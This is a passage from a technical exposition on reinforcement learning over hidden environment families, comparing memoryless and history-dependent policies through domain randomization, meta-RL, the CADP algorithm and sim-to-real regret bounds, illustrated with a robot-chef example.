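| Once | No | Nothing | All ten steps | 6 |
| Once | No | Earlier steps | All ten steps | 9.5 |
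| Once for ten one-step episodes | No | Nothing from earlier episodes | The whole trial | 6 |
| Once for ten one-step episodes | No | Earlier episodes | The whole trial | 9.5 |
| Once for ten one-step episodes | No | Earlier episodes | Each episode by itself | 6 |

These differences come from how long the environment lasts, whether the policy can see which one it is in, what the policy can remember, and which period the score covers. They don't depend on the number of simulators. A thousand simulators make up one large MDP if the policy is shown a label for each. Even a single simulator gives a family of MDPs with a hidden identity if it draws a friction coefficient at the start of each run and the policy isn't shown the value.

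Domain randomization usually belongs to the latter kind. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write its objective as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{m\sim p_\phi}\big[J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $m$ is one MDP, $p_\phi$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws it, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. In their experiments, $m$ consists of the masses and damping coefficients of a simulated robot's links and the strength of gravity, which makes nine numbers for a one-legged hopper and fifteen for a walker. The expectation over $m$ stands outside the return, so the simulator draws $m$ first and the whole run takes place in that one MDP. A hopper that remembered how its last few jumps went could therefore learn something about its own weight. But Vuong and colleagues define the policy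 as a distribution over actions given the current state, which leaves out that memory. The same formula with a history-dependent policy would describe a different problem, often with a higher best return.

### Why "one POMDP" does not settle the matter

Any family of MDPs with a prior over its members reduces to one POMDP. One could therefore object that training across the family is just training in one random environment, and that treating it as a family adds nothing.

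The objection is mathematically correct, since every row of the table describes a POMDP. But these POMDPs differ. The hidden part of the state keeps changing if the MDP's identity is redrawn before every step, while nothing is hidden if the policy sees the identity. An engineer who knows only that the problem is a single POMDP therefore can't tell whether the best return is 6 or 10, or whether the policy needs memory to reach it.

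The phrase also makes it easy to confuse a POMDP with an MDP. A memoryless policy is guaranteed to be good enough in a known MDP, but not in the merged POMDP, where the state that the agent sees does not have the Markov property. On the first step, Left gives a reward of 1 half the time, but once it has given 1 it will give 1 every time. A standard learning algorithm with a memoryless network is therefore searching a class of policies that may not contain a good one. The usual guarantee of finding the best policy fails even within that class. Su and Petrik point out that policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, converge to an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP with a finite table of states and actions, but that one can't expect the same when the policy has to serve several models at once.

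The modeller also has to decide where the POMDP ends. For the ten one-step episodes, a POMDP that covers the whole trial treats the resets between episodes as transitions and has a best return of 9.5. Modelling each episode as its own POMDP, starting from a belief of one half, gives ten copies of a problem where the best action is Safe. Both are valid POMDPs, but only the first describes a robot that will stay in the same kitchen.

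### Labelled and unlabelled tasks

In multi-task reinforcement learning, the policy receives the identity of its task (a single MDP), whereas in meta-reinforcement learning it has to adapt from experience without that information. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, built a benchmark for both, with 50 jobs for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or closing a drawer. They write the multi-task policy as $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, where $z$ encodes the task's identity, and test it on the tasks it trained on. The meta-learning policy gets no $z$, and they test it on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

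Each observation in *Meta-World* is a list of 39 numbers, three of which give the position of the goal. When the goal is meant to be hidden, the program replaces those three with zeros, so the same simulator can pose a labelled or an unlabelled problem. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the benchmark, keeps this division. The agent sees the goal and a task descriptor in the multi-task setting, and neither in the meta-learning setting.

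When the policy is shown the label, the best possible average return is the oracle return $\sum_i w_iV_i^*$. The policy could in principle reach it by treating each label as a separate problem, but a single network has to fit all of those problems with shared weights, which is hard in practice. Yu and colleagues designed their benchmark's rewards so that a standard algorithm could solve each task individually, but found that the algorithms of 2019 struggled with as few as ten tasks at once. McLean and colleagues retested three later architectures built for multi-task learning. With the newer of the benchmark's two sets of reward functions, success rates ranged from 74% to 85% on ten tasks and from 58% to 66% on fifty.

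One known cause is that weight changes that improve performance on one task can undo improvements on another. The scale of the rewards also matters a great deal. One of the three architectures scored 26% on ten tasks with the older reward functions, whose size varied more between tasks, and 74% with the newer ones. Missing information doesn't explain these effects, because the policy was always given its task.

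The benchmark's meta-learning policies have no task label and also face tasks they never trained on, so comparing their scores with multi-task scores doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the label. Either difficulty can occur without the other. In the running example, the task's identity is hidden but no task is new, because the designer knows A and B completely and the policy isn't told which one it is in. Conversely, an accurate label for a new task may be no help to a policy if the label is just a number that didn't appear in training.

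The scoring period differs too. McLean and colleagues give a meta-learning agent ten episodes to adapt to each test task and then score it on three more, so mistakes in the first ten don't lower its score. If the running example were scored this way, with one-step episodes and only the last few counting, trying Left early would carry no penalty, and a policy that adapts would earn 1 per scored episode, the same as the oracle. A score that includes the early episodes is more realistic for a robot that can break crockery while it finds its way around.

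### The best policy without memory

A memoryless policy has practical advantages even when the environment is hidden and lasting. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton studied preventive treatment of blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. They wanted a single treatment policy that accounts for all the models and is no more complicated than a policy based on one of them. A doctor can follow a chart that maps a patient's current condition to a prescription, but a rule that depends on the patient's whole history is much harder to print, check and explain.

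Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) credit the finite-horizon proof to Steimle and colleagues and the infinite-horizon proof to Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch.

Finding one policy that works in every environment can be hard even when each environment is trivial by itself. An example starts with a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_3$ is false". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. We can build one environment for each condition. In all of them, the agent visits the variables in the same order and declares each one true or false. It receives a reward of 1 as soon as a declaration satisfies that environment's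 condition, and the episode ends. The average return is 1 if and only if the agent's declarations satisfy the whole list, so finding a policy with this return is as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies every condition.

General-purpose optimisation software can solve small instances exactly, given enough time. Researchers use approximations for larger instances, and the main approximations differ in how they combine the environments.

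#### Averaging the environments

The simplest approach is to average the transition probabilities and rewards over the family, with weights $w_i$, and solve the resulting MDP. Su and Petrik call this the mean value problem. The averaged MDP is the $(\bar P,\bar r)$ given above, so the method finds the exact solution to a different problem, in which the environment is redrawn at random at every step.

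When the environments differ only in their rewards, averaging does no harm to a memoryless policy. The agent then passes through the same states with the same probabilities in every environment, so its expected return depends only on the average reward in each state. In the running example, averaging gives Safe, the best memoryless answer.

Averaging the MDPs can lead to the wrong choice when their transitions differ. For example, the robot chef might have ten steps to season a dish. It can take soy sauce from the shelf, which is worth 0.6, or spend one step walking to the cellar for salt, which is worth 1. The cellar door is unlocked in A and locked in B. Once at the cellar, the robot has time to pull the door nine times but can't go back for the soy sauce. In the averaged MDP, each pull succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so all nine fail with probability 1/512 and the trip is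 worth about 0.998. But a locked door actually stays locked however often the robot pulls it, so the trip is worth only 0.5. A policy that is optimal in the averaged MDP therefore goes to the cellar, even though the soy sauce is worth more.

#### One value function per environment

Weight-Select-Update (WSU), which Steimle and colleagues introduced, avoids this mistake by keeping a separate value function for each environment. It works backwards from the last step. At each time $t$ and state $s$ it calculates what every action would be worth in each environment,

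$$q_{t,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1,i}(s'),$$

and then selects the action with the largest weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\,q_{t,i}(s,a)$. The chosen action determines $v_{t,i}(s)$ for every environment, and the calculation moves on to the previous step. At the cellar door this gives a value of 1 in A and 0 in B. The weighted value of the trip is 0.5, and the robot takes the soy sauce.

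WSU's weakness is that it uses the initial weights $w_i$ in every state, although Su and Petrik observe that being in a state can be evidence about the environment. Suppose the running example began with a step that leads to a red room with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and otherwise to a blue room. The agent then chooses once among Left, Right and Safe. WSU gives A and B equal weight in both rooms, so it selects Safe and earns 0.6. But an agent in the red room is in A with probability 0.9, and an agent in the blue room is in B with probability 0.9, so playing Left in the red room and Right in the blue room earns 0.9 on average. This policy needs no memory, because the colour of the room is part of the current state.

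#### Weights that depend on the state

Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP), Su and Petrik's own algorithm, replaces the initial weights with the joint probability that the environment is $i$ and that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$. Call this $d^{\pi}_{t,i}(s)$. It depends on the policy $\pi$, since the policy influences which states the agent reaches. The calculation starts from the initial weights and moves forwards one step at a time, separately for each environment:

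$$d^{\pi}_{0,i}(s)=w_i\,\mu(s),\qquad d^{\pi}_{t+1,i}(s')=\sum_{s,a}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,d^{\pi}_{t,i}(s).$$

For the red room, this gives $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ for A and $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ for B. Left then scores 0.45, Right 0.05 and Safe $0.6\times0.5=0.30$, so CADP selects Left.

These numbers resemble a belief, but an agent's belief depends on its whole history in a run, so two agents in the same state may hold different beliefs. The joint weight depends only on the state, the time and the policy, so a designer can calculate it before deployment and a memoryless policy can use it.

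The same weights appear in the gradient of the average return. Su and Petrik prove that

$$\frac{\partial J_w(\pi)}{\partial \pi_t(a\mid s)}=\sum_i d^{\pi}_{t,i}(s)\,q^{\pi}_{t,i}(s,a).$$

In words, each environment contributes to the effect of making action $a$ more likely in state $s$ in proportion to how often the agent reaches $s$ in that environment, multiplied by the value of $a$ there. The right-hand side does not depend on $\pi_t$, so if the policy is fixed at every other time step, the average return is linear in the action probabilities at time $t$, and picking the best action in each state maximises it. Repeating this one time step at a time is called coordinate ascent.

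Each round of CADP goes through the time steps twice. A forward pass calculates the joint weights under the old policy $\pi^{n-1}$. A backward pass then updates the policy from the last step to the first:

$$\pi^n_t(s)\in\arg\max_a\sum_i d^{\pi^{n-1}}_{t,i}(s)\,q^{\pi^n}_{t,i}(s,a).$$

The formula mixes two policies, but each update uses the right quantities for the current policy. The weights at time $t$ depend only on choices made before $t$, which the backward pass has not yet reached, and the values depend only on choices made after $t$, which it has already updated. The average return never falls from one round to the next, and because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the algorithm must stop. One round takes about as much computation as solving every environment once. In the worst case, the number of rounds can be exponential.

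CADP can still stop at a suboptimal policy. Suppose the agent first chooses a north or a south door. Only the north door leads to a control room in A, and only the south door does in B. The wrong door ends the episode with no reward. In the control room, Left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while Right gives 0 in A and 1.5 in B. With equal weights, "north, then Left" has an average return of 0.5, "south, then Right" has 0.75, and the other two combinations have zero. Changing either choice in "north, then Left" on its own reduces the return to zero, so an algorithm that starts there and changes one choice at a time stays there. Su and Petrik call such a policy a local maximum, because no change in a single state improves it.

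This can't happen in a single known MDP, where the best action in the control room is the same whichever door the agent used, so working backwards finds it. With several environments, the choice of door changes which environments the agent is likely to be in when it reaches the control room, and hence which action is best there.

### Results with and without memory

Su and Petrik tested these methods on problems where a designer has only a probability distribution over possible environments, based on some data. They drew a training set of environments from the distribution, computed a policy, and measured its average return on a separate test set. Their small pest-control problem has 51 states, five actions and 100 environments in each set. They also ran three history-dependent methods.

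| Method | Uses history? | River swimming | Pest control | Pest control, small | Inventory | HIV treatment (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | No | 201 | −704 | −2147 | 323 | 42 |
| WSU | No | 203 | −542 | −1915 | 323 | 42 |
| CADP | No | 204 | −361 | −1067 | 323 | 42 |
| MixTS | Yes | 167 | −1761 | −2857 | 327 | −1 |
| QMDP | Yes | 190 | no result | no result | no result | 40 |
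| POMCP | Yes | 58 | no result | no result | no result | 30 |
| Oracle | Told the identity | 210 | −168 | −882 | 332 | 53 |

The weighting of the environments makes a large difference in pest control. On the small version, the averaged model falls 1,265 points short of the oracle. Without using memory, WSU recovers 18% of that shortfall and CADP recovers 85%. CADP took 5.4 minutes and WSU just under one minute. On the other three problems the memoryless methods are nearly or exactly tied, so the weighting hardly matters there. CADP reached essentially the same return on the small pest-control problem from three different starting policies, one of them random, so local maxima caused no visible trouble there. However, Su and Petrik report that check for one problem only, and all three runs could have missed a better policy.

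The history-dependent methods did worse than CADP on almost every problem. MixTS beat CADP on inventory, 327 to 323, but did much worse on the other problems. The POMDP methods, QMDP and POMCP, failed to finish within 15 hours on three of the five problems. On river swimming, QMDP took almost 12 hours to find a worse policy than the one CADP found in 17 seconds.

These results mean only that the solvers didn't find the best policy that uses memory, not that memory is harmful. The running example shows how this can happen with QMDP, an approximation that values each action as if the agent will learn the hidden state immediately afterwards. On the first of ten steps, QMDP values Left at $0.5+9=9.5$ and Safe at $0.6+9=9.6$, where the 9 is what an agent that knows its environment earns over the remaining nine steps. It therefore plays Safe, which reveals nothing, so the belief stays at one half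 and QMDP picks Safe again on every later step. It earns 6 in total, the same as a memoryless policy, even though it tracks the belief perfectly.

MixTS has a different flaw. It is a form of Thompson sampling, which picks an environment at random according to the current belief, acts as if it were the true one, and then updates the belief. In the running example it would never play Safe, because Safe isn't the best action in either environment. This loses little reward over a long trial, but in a one-step trial it earns 0.5 where Safe would earn 0.6. Su and Petrik likewise point out that the method's guarantees hold only over long horizons.

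Their tests were also rather unfavourable to learning. Most of the problems have a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward 22 steps ahead counts for only a tenth of an immediate one, and knowledge gained late adds very little to the return. Extending the horizon from 50 steps to 150 barely changes most of the returns. MixTS came out ahead only on Inventory, which has a discount factor of 0.95, though a single case may be a coincidence. Su and Petrik's version of MixTS also updates its belief from the rewards alone and ignores the information in state transitions. The experiments are good evidence that CADP beats these particular solvers on short effective horizons, but much weaker evidence about what a well-trained policy with memory could do.

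### How the loss grows with time

A memoryless policy can earn less total reward than one with memory, and the gap can grow without limit as the trial gets longer. Su and Petrik prove this with an example that has two models, each given a weight of one half here. The agent starts in a central state and chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 in both models. Action 2 gives a reward of 0 in the first model and 3 in the second, and it leads to a different state in each model. After either action, the agent returns to the central state one step later, and the next round begins.

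After action 2, the agent's new state reveals the model. A policy with memory can therefore take action 2 once and then always choose the right action for that model. A memoryless policy forgets this evidence when it returns to the central state. Its best option is to take action 1 every time, for an average of 2 per round. An agent that knows the model averages 2.5. Over 100 rounds, the memoryless policy earns 200, while the policy with memory earns 1.5 in the first round and 2.5 in each of the others, for a total of 249.

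The memoryless policy's regret against the best history-dependent policy is therefore 4 after ten rounds and 49 after a hundred. It grows linearly with time. We expect an agent that learns to have sublinear regret, which means its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the running example, each extra step also adds 0.4 to the gap between Safe and a policy that has identified its environment.

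The published theorem states this result incorrectly. As printed, Theorem 5.3 says that for some family there is no memoryless policy $\pi$, no $c>0$ and no $t'>0$ such that

$$R_t(\pi)\le c\cdot t\quad\text{for all } t\ge t',$$

where $R_t(\pi)$ is the regret after $t$ steps. This inequality doesn't express sublinear regret. It only requires the regret to grow no faster than linearly, and every policy meets that requirement when rewards are bounded. In the example no step pays more than 3, so $c=3$ works for any policy at all, and the theorem as printed is false.

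The proof in the supplementary material is for the opposite inequality, $R_t(\pi)\ge c\cdot t$, which is the one the surrounding text relies on. The proof also has a smaller error. It counts losses against an oracle that knows the model from the start, but the theorem defines regret against the best history-dependent policy. After two steps, the policy has made only one choice, so memory can't yet have helped. The best memoryless policy therefore has no regret at that point, but the proof assigns it some.

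The repair is easy. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the first model, a history-dependent policy that opens with action 2 loses at most $2\lambda$ to the oracle over the whole trial, however long it lasts. For every memoryless policy,

$$R_t(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{2\lambda,\,1-\lambda\}}{2}\,t-2\lambda .$$

The subtracted term is a constant, so the regret is still linear. The corrected theorem shows that in some families, every memoryless policy has regret that grows at least linearly with time. It does not bound regret in families where one policy is close to optimal everywhere, as seems to be true of the inventory problem.

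An adaptive policy can keep some of the simplicity of memoryless policies. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) propose computing a small set of memoryless policies in advance and using a lightweight selector to choose among them during deployment. They judge a set by how far its best policy for each possible environment falls short of the optimal policy there. Checking a given set against this standard is already very hard in general, even when each policy in it is deterministic. In Su and Petrik's example, a set that contains "always action 1" and "always action 2" has no loss by this measure in either model. The measure leaves out any reward lost while the selector identifies the model, which requires taking action 2 at least once.

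## Why a hidden, lasting environment calls for a policy that learns

In Su and Petrik's two-model example, a memoryless policy loses about half a point per round to a policy that remembers a single observation. Memory doesn't always help that much, and sometimes it doesn't help at all. The argument for a policy that learns during deployment has five premises:

1. The policy runs in one member of the environment family. It isn't told which one, and the member stays the same for the whole trial.
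2. In some state that the agent can't avoid, no single action is best in every member.
3. The agent's observations differ between members, so experience is evidence about which one it is in.
4. The agent can afford to collect this evidence and can recover from a wrong guess.
5. The training distribution includes the real environment.

If all five hold, the best single policy adapts as its history grows.

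If the same actions were best in every member, the policy would not need to learn which member it was in. For example, if Left gave a reward of 1 in both A and B, always playing Left would earn the oracle return in both. When the best actions differ, every memoryless policy falls short of the oracle return in at least one member. An adaptive policy can recover some of that shortfall, but only if its experience distinguishes the members, the rest of the trial makes up for the reward lost while finding out, and training has prepared the policy for the evidence it encounters.

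An engineer doesn't have to check all of this in advance. History-dependent policies include the memoryless ones, so a search for the best history-dependent policy returns one that adapts if and only if adapting improves performance.

Meta-reinforcement learning is a search of this kind. In a simplified version of the notation of Beck and colleagues, it maximises

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{i\sim w}\Big[\sum_{n=K+1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[G_n\mid f_\theta,M_i\big]\Big],$$

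where $f_\theta$ is the learned procedure that turns the data so far into a policy, $G_n$ is the return of episode $n$, and the first $K$ of the trial's $N$ episodes don't count. With $K=0$ this is the average return over the whole trial. Since $f_\theta$ and the policies it produces amount to one history-dependent policy, maximising the objective means finding the best history-dependent policy for the family. Domain randomization has the same aim when the policy has memory that lasts for the trial. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence to restate theorems about domain randomization as theorems about meta-learning.

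### Solving the running example

Suppose the agent plays Left on the first step, stays with Left if it pays 1, and switches to Right if it pays 0. In A it earns $H$, and in B it earns $H-1$. The two are equally likely, so it averages $H-0.5$, while always playing Safe earns $0.6H$. The difference is

$$(H-0.5)-0.6H=0.4H-0.5,$$

which is positive when $H$ is above 1.25. In a one-step trial Safe wins by 0.6 to 0.5. In a two-step trial the adaptive policy wins by 1.5 to 1.2, and over ten steps by 9.5 to 6.

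No other policy does better when $H$ is at least 2. Playing Safe reveals nothing, so the only real decision is when to first try Left or Right. An agent that waits $k$ steps earns $0.6k$ while it waits and $H-k-0.5$ on average afterwards, for a total of $H-0.5-0.4k$. Each step of delay lowers the total by 0.4, so the agent should try Left or Right on the first step.

The break-even number of steps increases with Safe's reward. If that reward were $c$ instead of 0.6, trying Left would be worthwhile only for $H>0.5/(1-c)$, which means more than five steps for $c=0.9$ and more than fifty for $c=0.99$.

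Identifying the current member also takes longer in a larger family. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely members and $M$ risky actions, and action $i$ gives a reward of 1 in member $i$ and 0 in the others. An agent that tries the actions in turn makes $(M-1)/2$ mistakes on average. With 100 members, it needs a trial of at least 124 steps to beat Safe, which gives 0.6 per step.

### No feedback and no second chances

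Suppose next that the agent never observes its rewards, like a robot chef whose diners leave without comment. The history then contains only the agent's own choices, which provide no evidence about the environment, so its belief in A stays at one half. On every step, the expected reward is 0.5 for Left or Right and 0.6 for Safe. Safe is therefore optimal for every $H$, even though the environment is hidden and lasting and the two members have different best actions.

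In another variant, the agent sees its rewards, but a wrong guess ends the episode, and the trial is one episode long. Guessing earns $H$ half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages $0.5H$. Safe earns $0.6H$, so it is better at every $H$. Playing Safe for a while before guessing doesn't help, because guessing still earns an average of only 0.5 per remaining step. A wrong guess fully reveals the environment, but the trial ends before the agent can use that knowledge.

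A risk of disaster doesn't always rule out exploring, however. If a wrong guess ends the episode only with probability $q$, guessing earns

$$0.5H+0.5(1-q)(H-1)$$

on average. Over ten steps this beats Safe as long as $q$ is below about 0.78. The threshold is so high because the only penalty here is the loss of later rewards. It would be lower if a wrong guess also broke the robot or hurt someone.

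The best policy also depends on whether the trial continues after the episode ends. If the same environment lasts for $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each, a wrong guess loses the reward from one episode, and the agent plays correctly in the rest. Guessing then earns $(N-0.5)H$ on average, against $0.6NH$ for Safe, so it is better when there are at least two episodes. If a robot will cook in one kitchen for years, spoiling one dinner to find out which jar holds the salt is acceptable, but starting a fire that destroys the kitchen is not, because that would end the whole trial.

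### How a Bayes-optimal policy values information

Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied how to compute optimal behaviour in Bayes-adaptive MDPs, where the agent's belief is part of the state. When the rewards are unknown too, the value of state $s$ and belief $b$ with $k$ steps left is

$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\sum_i b(i)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\mathbb E_i\big[V_{k-1}(s',b')\big]\Big].$$

The inner expectation is over the next state $s'$ and the observed reward in member $i$, and $b'$ is the belief updated on both. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) splits this update into two stages. The agent first updates its belief from the next state and uses the result to predict the reward, then updates the belief again from the reward it observes. If a kitchen turns out to look like B, the agent expects B's rewards before receiving any.

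In this equation, information adds value only through $V_{k-1}(s',b')$, the reward that the agent expects to earn later with its new belief. On the first of ten steps in the running example, Left is worth $0.5+9=9.5$, because the agent will know its environment for the remaining nine steps. Safe is worth $0.6+8.5=9.1$, because the agent will still have to find out which environment it is in. Left therefore earns 0.1 less than Safe immediately but 0.5 more later. On the last step there is no later reward, so a Bayes-optimal agent whose belief is still one half plays Safe.

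Noise makes information less valuable. Suppose Left pays 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, Right does the reverse, and Safe still pays 0.6 for certain. If Left pays once, the belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and playing Left again is worth $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. In a two-step trial, exploring therefore earns $0.5+0.68=1.18$ on average, slightly less than the 1.2 from Safe. In a three-step trial, exploring earns 1.892 and Safe earns 1.8. The best policy starts with Left and repeats it if it pays. If the second attempt fails, the belief in A returns to 0.5, so the agent plays Safe on the last step.

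A Bayes-optimal policy adapts to its environment but doesn't necessarily identify it. It stops exploring when the expected benefit of more information no longer exceeds the reward given up to get it. For the rest of the trial, it may choose actions that do reasonably well across the environments that remain plausible. If the first $K$ episodes don't count towards the objective, exploring during them sacrifices no reward that counts, and Beck and colleagues note that this encourages more risk-taking.

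### Guarantees for domain randomization

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) bound the sim-to-real gap, which is how far a trained policy's return in the real environment falls below the oracle return. They model a simulator with adjustable settings as a family $\mathcal U$ of MDPs, one of which, $M^*$, is the real environment. Domain randomization is then a latent MDP with a uniform distribution $\nu$ over the family, and they assume that training finds its best history-dependent policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$. The gap is this policy's regret in the real environment, $J^*_{M^*}-J_{M^*}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})$, where $J^*_{M^*}$ is the oracle return. Training uses no data from the real environment, so any adaptation has to come from the policy's memory during deployment.

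Most of their results require a bounded diameter. In a family with diameter $D$, an agent that knows the environment and takes the fastest route can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. This condition rules out irreversible mistakes.

Without that condition, the gap can grow linearly with $H$. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent begins in front of $M$ doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and the others lead to rooms that give no reward. The agent can never leave the room it enters, so a wrong choice is as final as a wrong guess that ends the episode. The right door depends only on which environment the agent is in, and the agent has no evidence about that when it chooses. With ten doors and 100 steps after the choice, the oracle collects a total reward of 100, while the best possible policy averages 10.

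The main bounds, without constant factors, are as follows. $S$ is the number of states, $M$ is the number of members, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Condition on the family | Sim-to-real gap |
|---|---|
| Finite, bounded diameter, any two members differ by at least $\delta$ somewhere | At most $D M^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$ |
| Finite, bounded diameter | At most $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ |
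| Finite, bounded diameter, any policy at all | At least $\sqrt{DMH}$ in the worst case |
| Unbounded diameter | Can be proportional to $H$ |

The condition in the first row is called separation. For any two members, there must be a state and an action for which the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities sum to at least $\delta$. The agent can go to that state, try the action repeatedly and see which member predicts the results better.

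Without separation, some members may be so similar that the agent can't tell them apart during the trial. The gap still grows more slowly than $H$, because the transitions the agent sees also determine its reward. The agent loses little reward by acting on a wrong candidate that keeps predicting the outcomes correctly, and it notices when the predictions are wrong often enough to matter.

This reasoning depends on what the agent observes. Chen and colleagues assume that the members share one reward function and differ only in their transitions, and they remark that the results extend easily to rewards that also vary. But their histories contain only states and actions, so the extension works only if the agent also observes its rewards. The running example without feedback shows why. It has only two members and one state, yet even the best policy, Safe, has a gap of $0.4H$.

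### From one good policy to the trained policy

We know that $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has the highest average return, but not exactly what it does. Chen and colleagues therefore design a policy they can analyse, which they call a base policy, and prove that $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ can't be much worse than it.

Suppose the base policy $\hat\pi$ has a gap of at most $C$ in every member. Its average gap is then also at most $C$. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has the highest average return, it has the lowest average gap, so

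$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(J_i^*-J_i(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\big)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(J_i^*-J_i(\hat\pi)\big)\;\le\;C .$$

No policy beats the oracle, so every term on the left is at least zero. Each term is therefore no larger than the sum, which is at most $MC$. So the gap of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is at most $MC$ in every member, including the real one (their Lemma 1).

The remaining step is to find good base policies, which Chen and colleagues do by elimination for separated families. The agent picks two remaining candidates, travels to the state where they differ most, tries the revealing action many times and discards the less likely candidate. It repeats this until one is left, after at most $M-1$ eliminations, then follows that candidate's optimal policy. Each visit to a revealing state may require trying all $M$ candidates' directions for up to $2D$ steps each, because the agent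 doesn't know which directions are right. Together, the eliminations and the travel give the base policy a gap proportional to $DM^2$, and Lemma 1 adds the third factor of $M$.

For families without separation, they use optimism. The agent assumes that it is in whichever remaining candidate offers the highest long-run reward and plays the optimal policy for it. It compares the states it reaches with the candidate's predictions, and discards the candidate once the difference is too large to be chance. If the candidate's predictions hold up, the agent earns at least as much as it expected to in the real environment, apart from small errors. During the $n$ steps before it discards a candidate, it loses at most about $D\sqrt{n\log(MH)}$. The worst case is when all $M$ candidates last equally long, $H/M$ steps each, and the total is then

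$$M\cdot D\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{M}\log(MH)}=D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)} .$$

Multiplying by $M$, as Lemma 1 requires, gives the $M^3$ under the square root. The adaptive policy in the running example is a very small case of this method. The agent assumes A, plays Left, and stops assuming A if Left gives no reward.

### What square-root growth means

If a policy's gap were exactly $\sqrt H$, it would be 10 points over 100 steps, 100 points over 10,000 steps and 1,000 points over a million, so the loss per step would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. A policy that always plays Safe in the running example loses 0.4 per step however long the trial lasts. For separated families the gap grows more slowly than $\sqrt H$. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles $\log H$, so the cube of the logarithm rises eightfold while the number of steps rises a hundredfold. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*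 (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reduces the cubed logarithm in this bound to a single logarithm, though the bound still grows with $M^3$.

Growth proportional to $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Consider $M$ slot machines that each pay half the time, except that in member $i$ of the family, machine $i$ pays with a slightly higher probability, $0.5+\varepsilon$. Detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls per machine, or $M/\varepsilon^2$ in total. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{M/H}$, the whole trial is barely long enough to find the better machine, so the agent loses $\varepsilon$ on most steps, or about $\sqrt{MH}$ in total. A construction with slower-moving states adds the factor $\sqrt D$. As worded, the theorem lets the family depend on the policy, which would make it a weak result, but the proof uses one fixed family, so the result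 applies even to a policy designed for that family.

The upper and lower bounds on the gap grow at the same rate with $H$, apart from the logarithm, but they differ by roughly a factor of $M\sqrt D$. The upper bound is loose enough to limit its practical use. No policy can lose more than $H$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $H$. With ten members, a diameter of ten and a constant factor of 1, that takes about 1.7 million steps, or roughly two days at ten decisions per second. With 100 members it takes about 2.6 billion steps, or more than eight years. The true constant could make these figures much larger or smaller. The theorem is good evidence that memory changes the loss from linear to sublinear, but an engineer can't use it to work out how long a particular robot needs.

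### Large families and rare environments

Lemma 1 multiplies the base policy's gap by $M$. Another of Chen and colleagues' examples shows that this loss can be real, not just the result of a crude step in the proof. The example has two actions and $4H+5$ members. The ordinary action yields 0.5 in every member. The other yields 1 in one special member and less than 0.25 in all the rest.

With 100 steps there are 405 members. Testing the other action once loses more than 0.25 points in each of the 404 ordinary members, or more than 101 points in total, and gains at most 50 points in the special one. The policy with the best average therefore never tests it and loses 50 points in the special member. If the rewards are free of noise, a policy that tests the action once loses less than half a point in every member. The policy with the best average then loses at least 100 times as much as this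 one in the special member, even though training included that member. Lemma 1 allows a factor of 405, which is at most about four times the actual factor here.

When the family is infinite, as it is whenever a simulator draws friction from a continuous range, a factor of $M$ makes no sense. Chen and colleagues replace it with the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. If $\mathcal C_\varepsilon$ is the set of members within distance $\varepsilon$ of $M^*$, the gap is at most of order

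$$\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\mathcal N)}}{\nu(\mathcal C_\varepsilon)}+L\varepsilon .$$

Here $d_e$ and $\mathcal N$ measure how varied the family is, and $L$ limits how fast the policy's return changes between neighbouring environments. The coverage $\nu(\mathcal C_\varepsilon)$ matters most. If one draw in a hundred lands near the real environment, the bound is a hundred times larger than if every draw did.

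Coverage shrinks quickly as the number of randomised parameters grows. Vuong and colleagues' simulated hopper has nine. If "close" means that each parameter lies within a band a tenth as wide as its range, a uniform draw is close with probability one in a billion. Doubling the width of every range makes the ranges more likely to include the real hopper but cuts coverage by a factor of 512.

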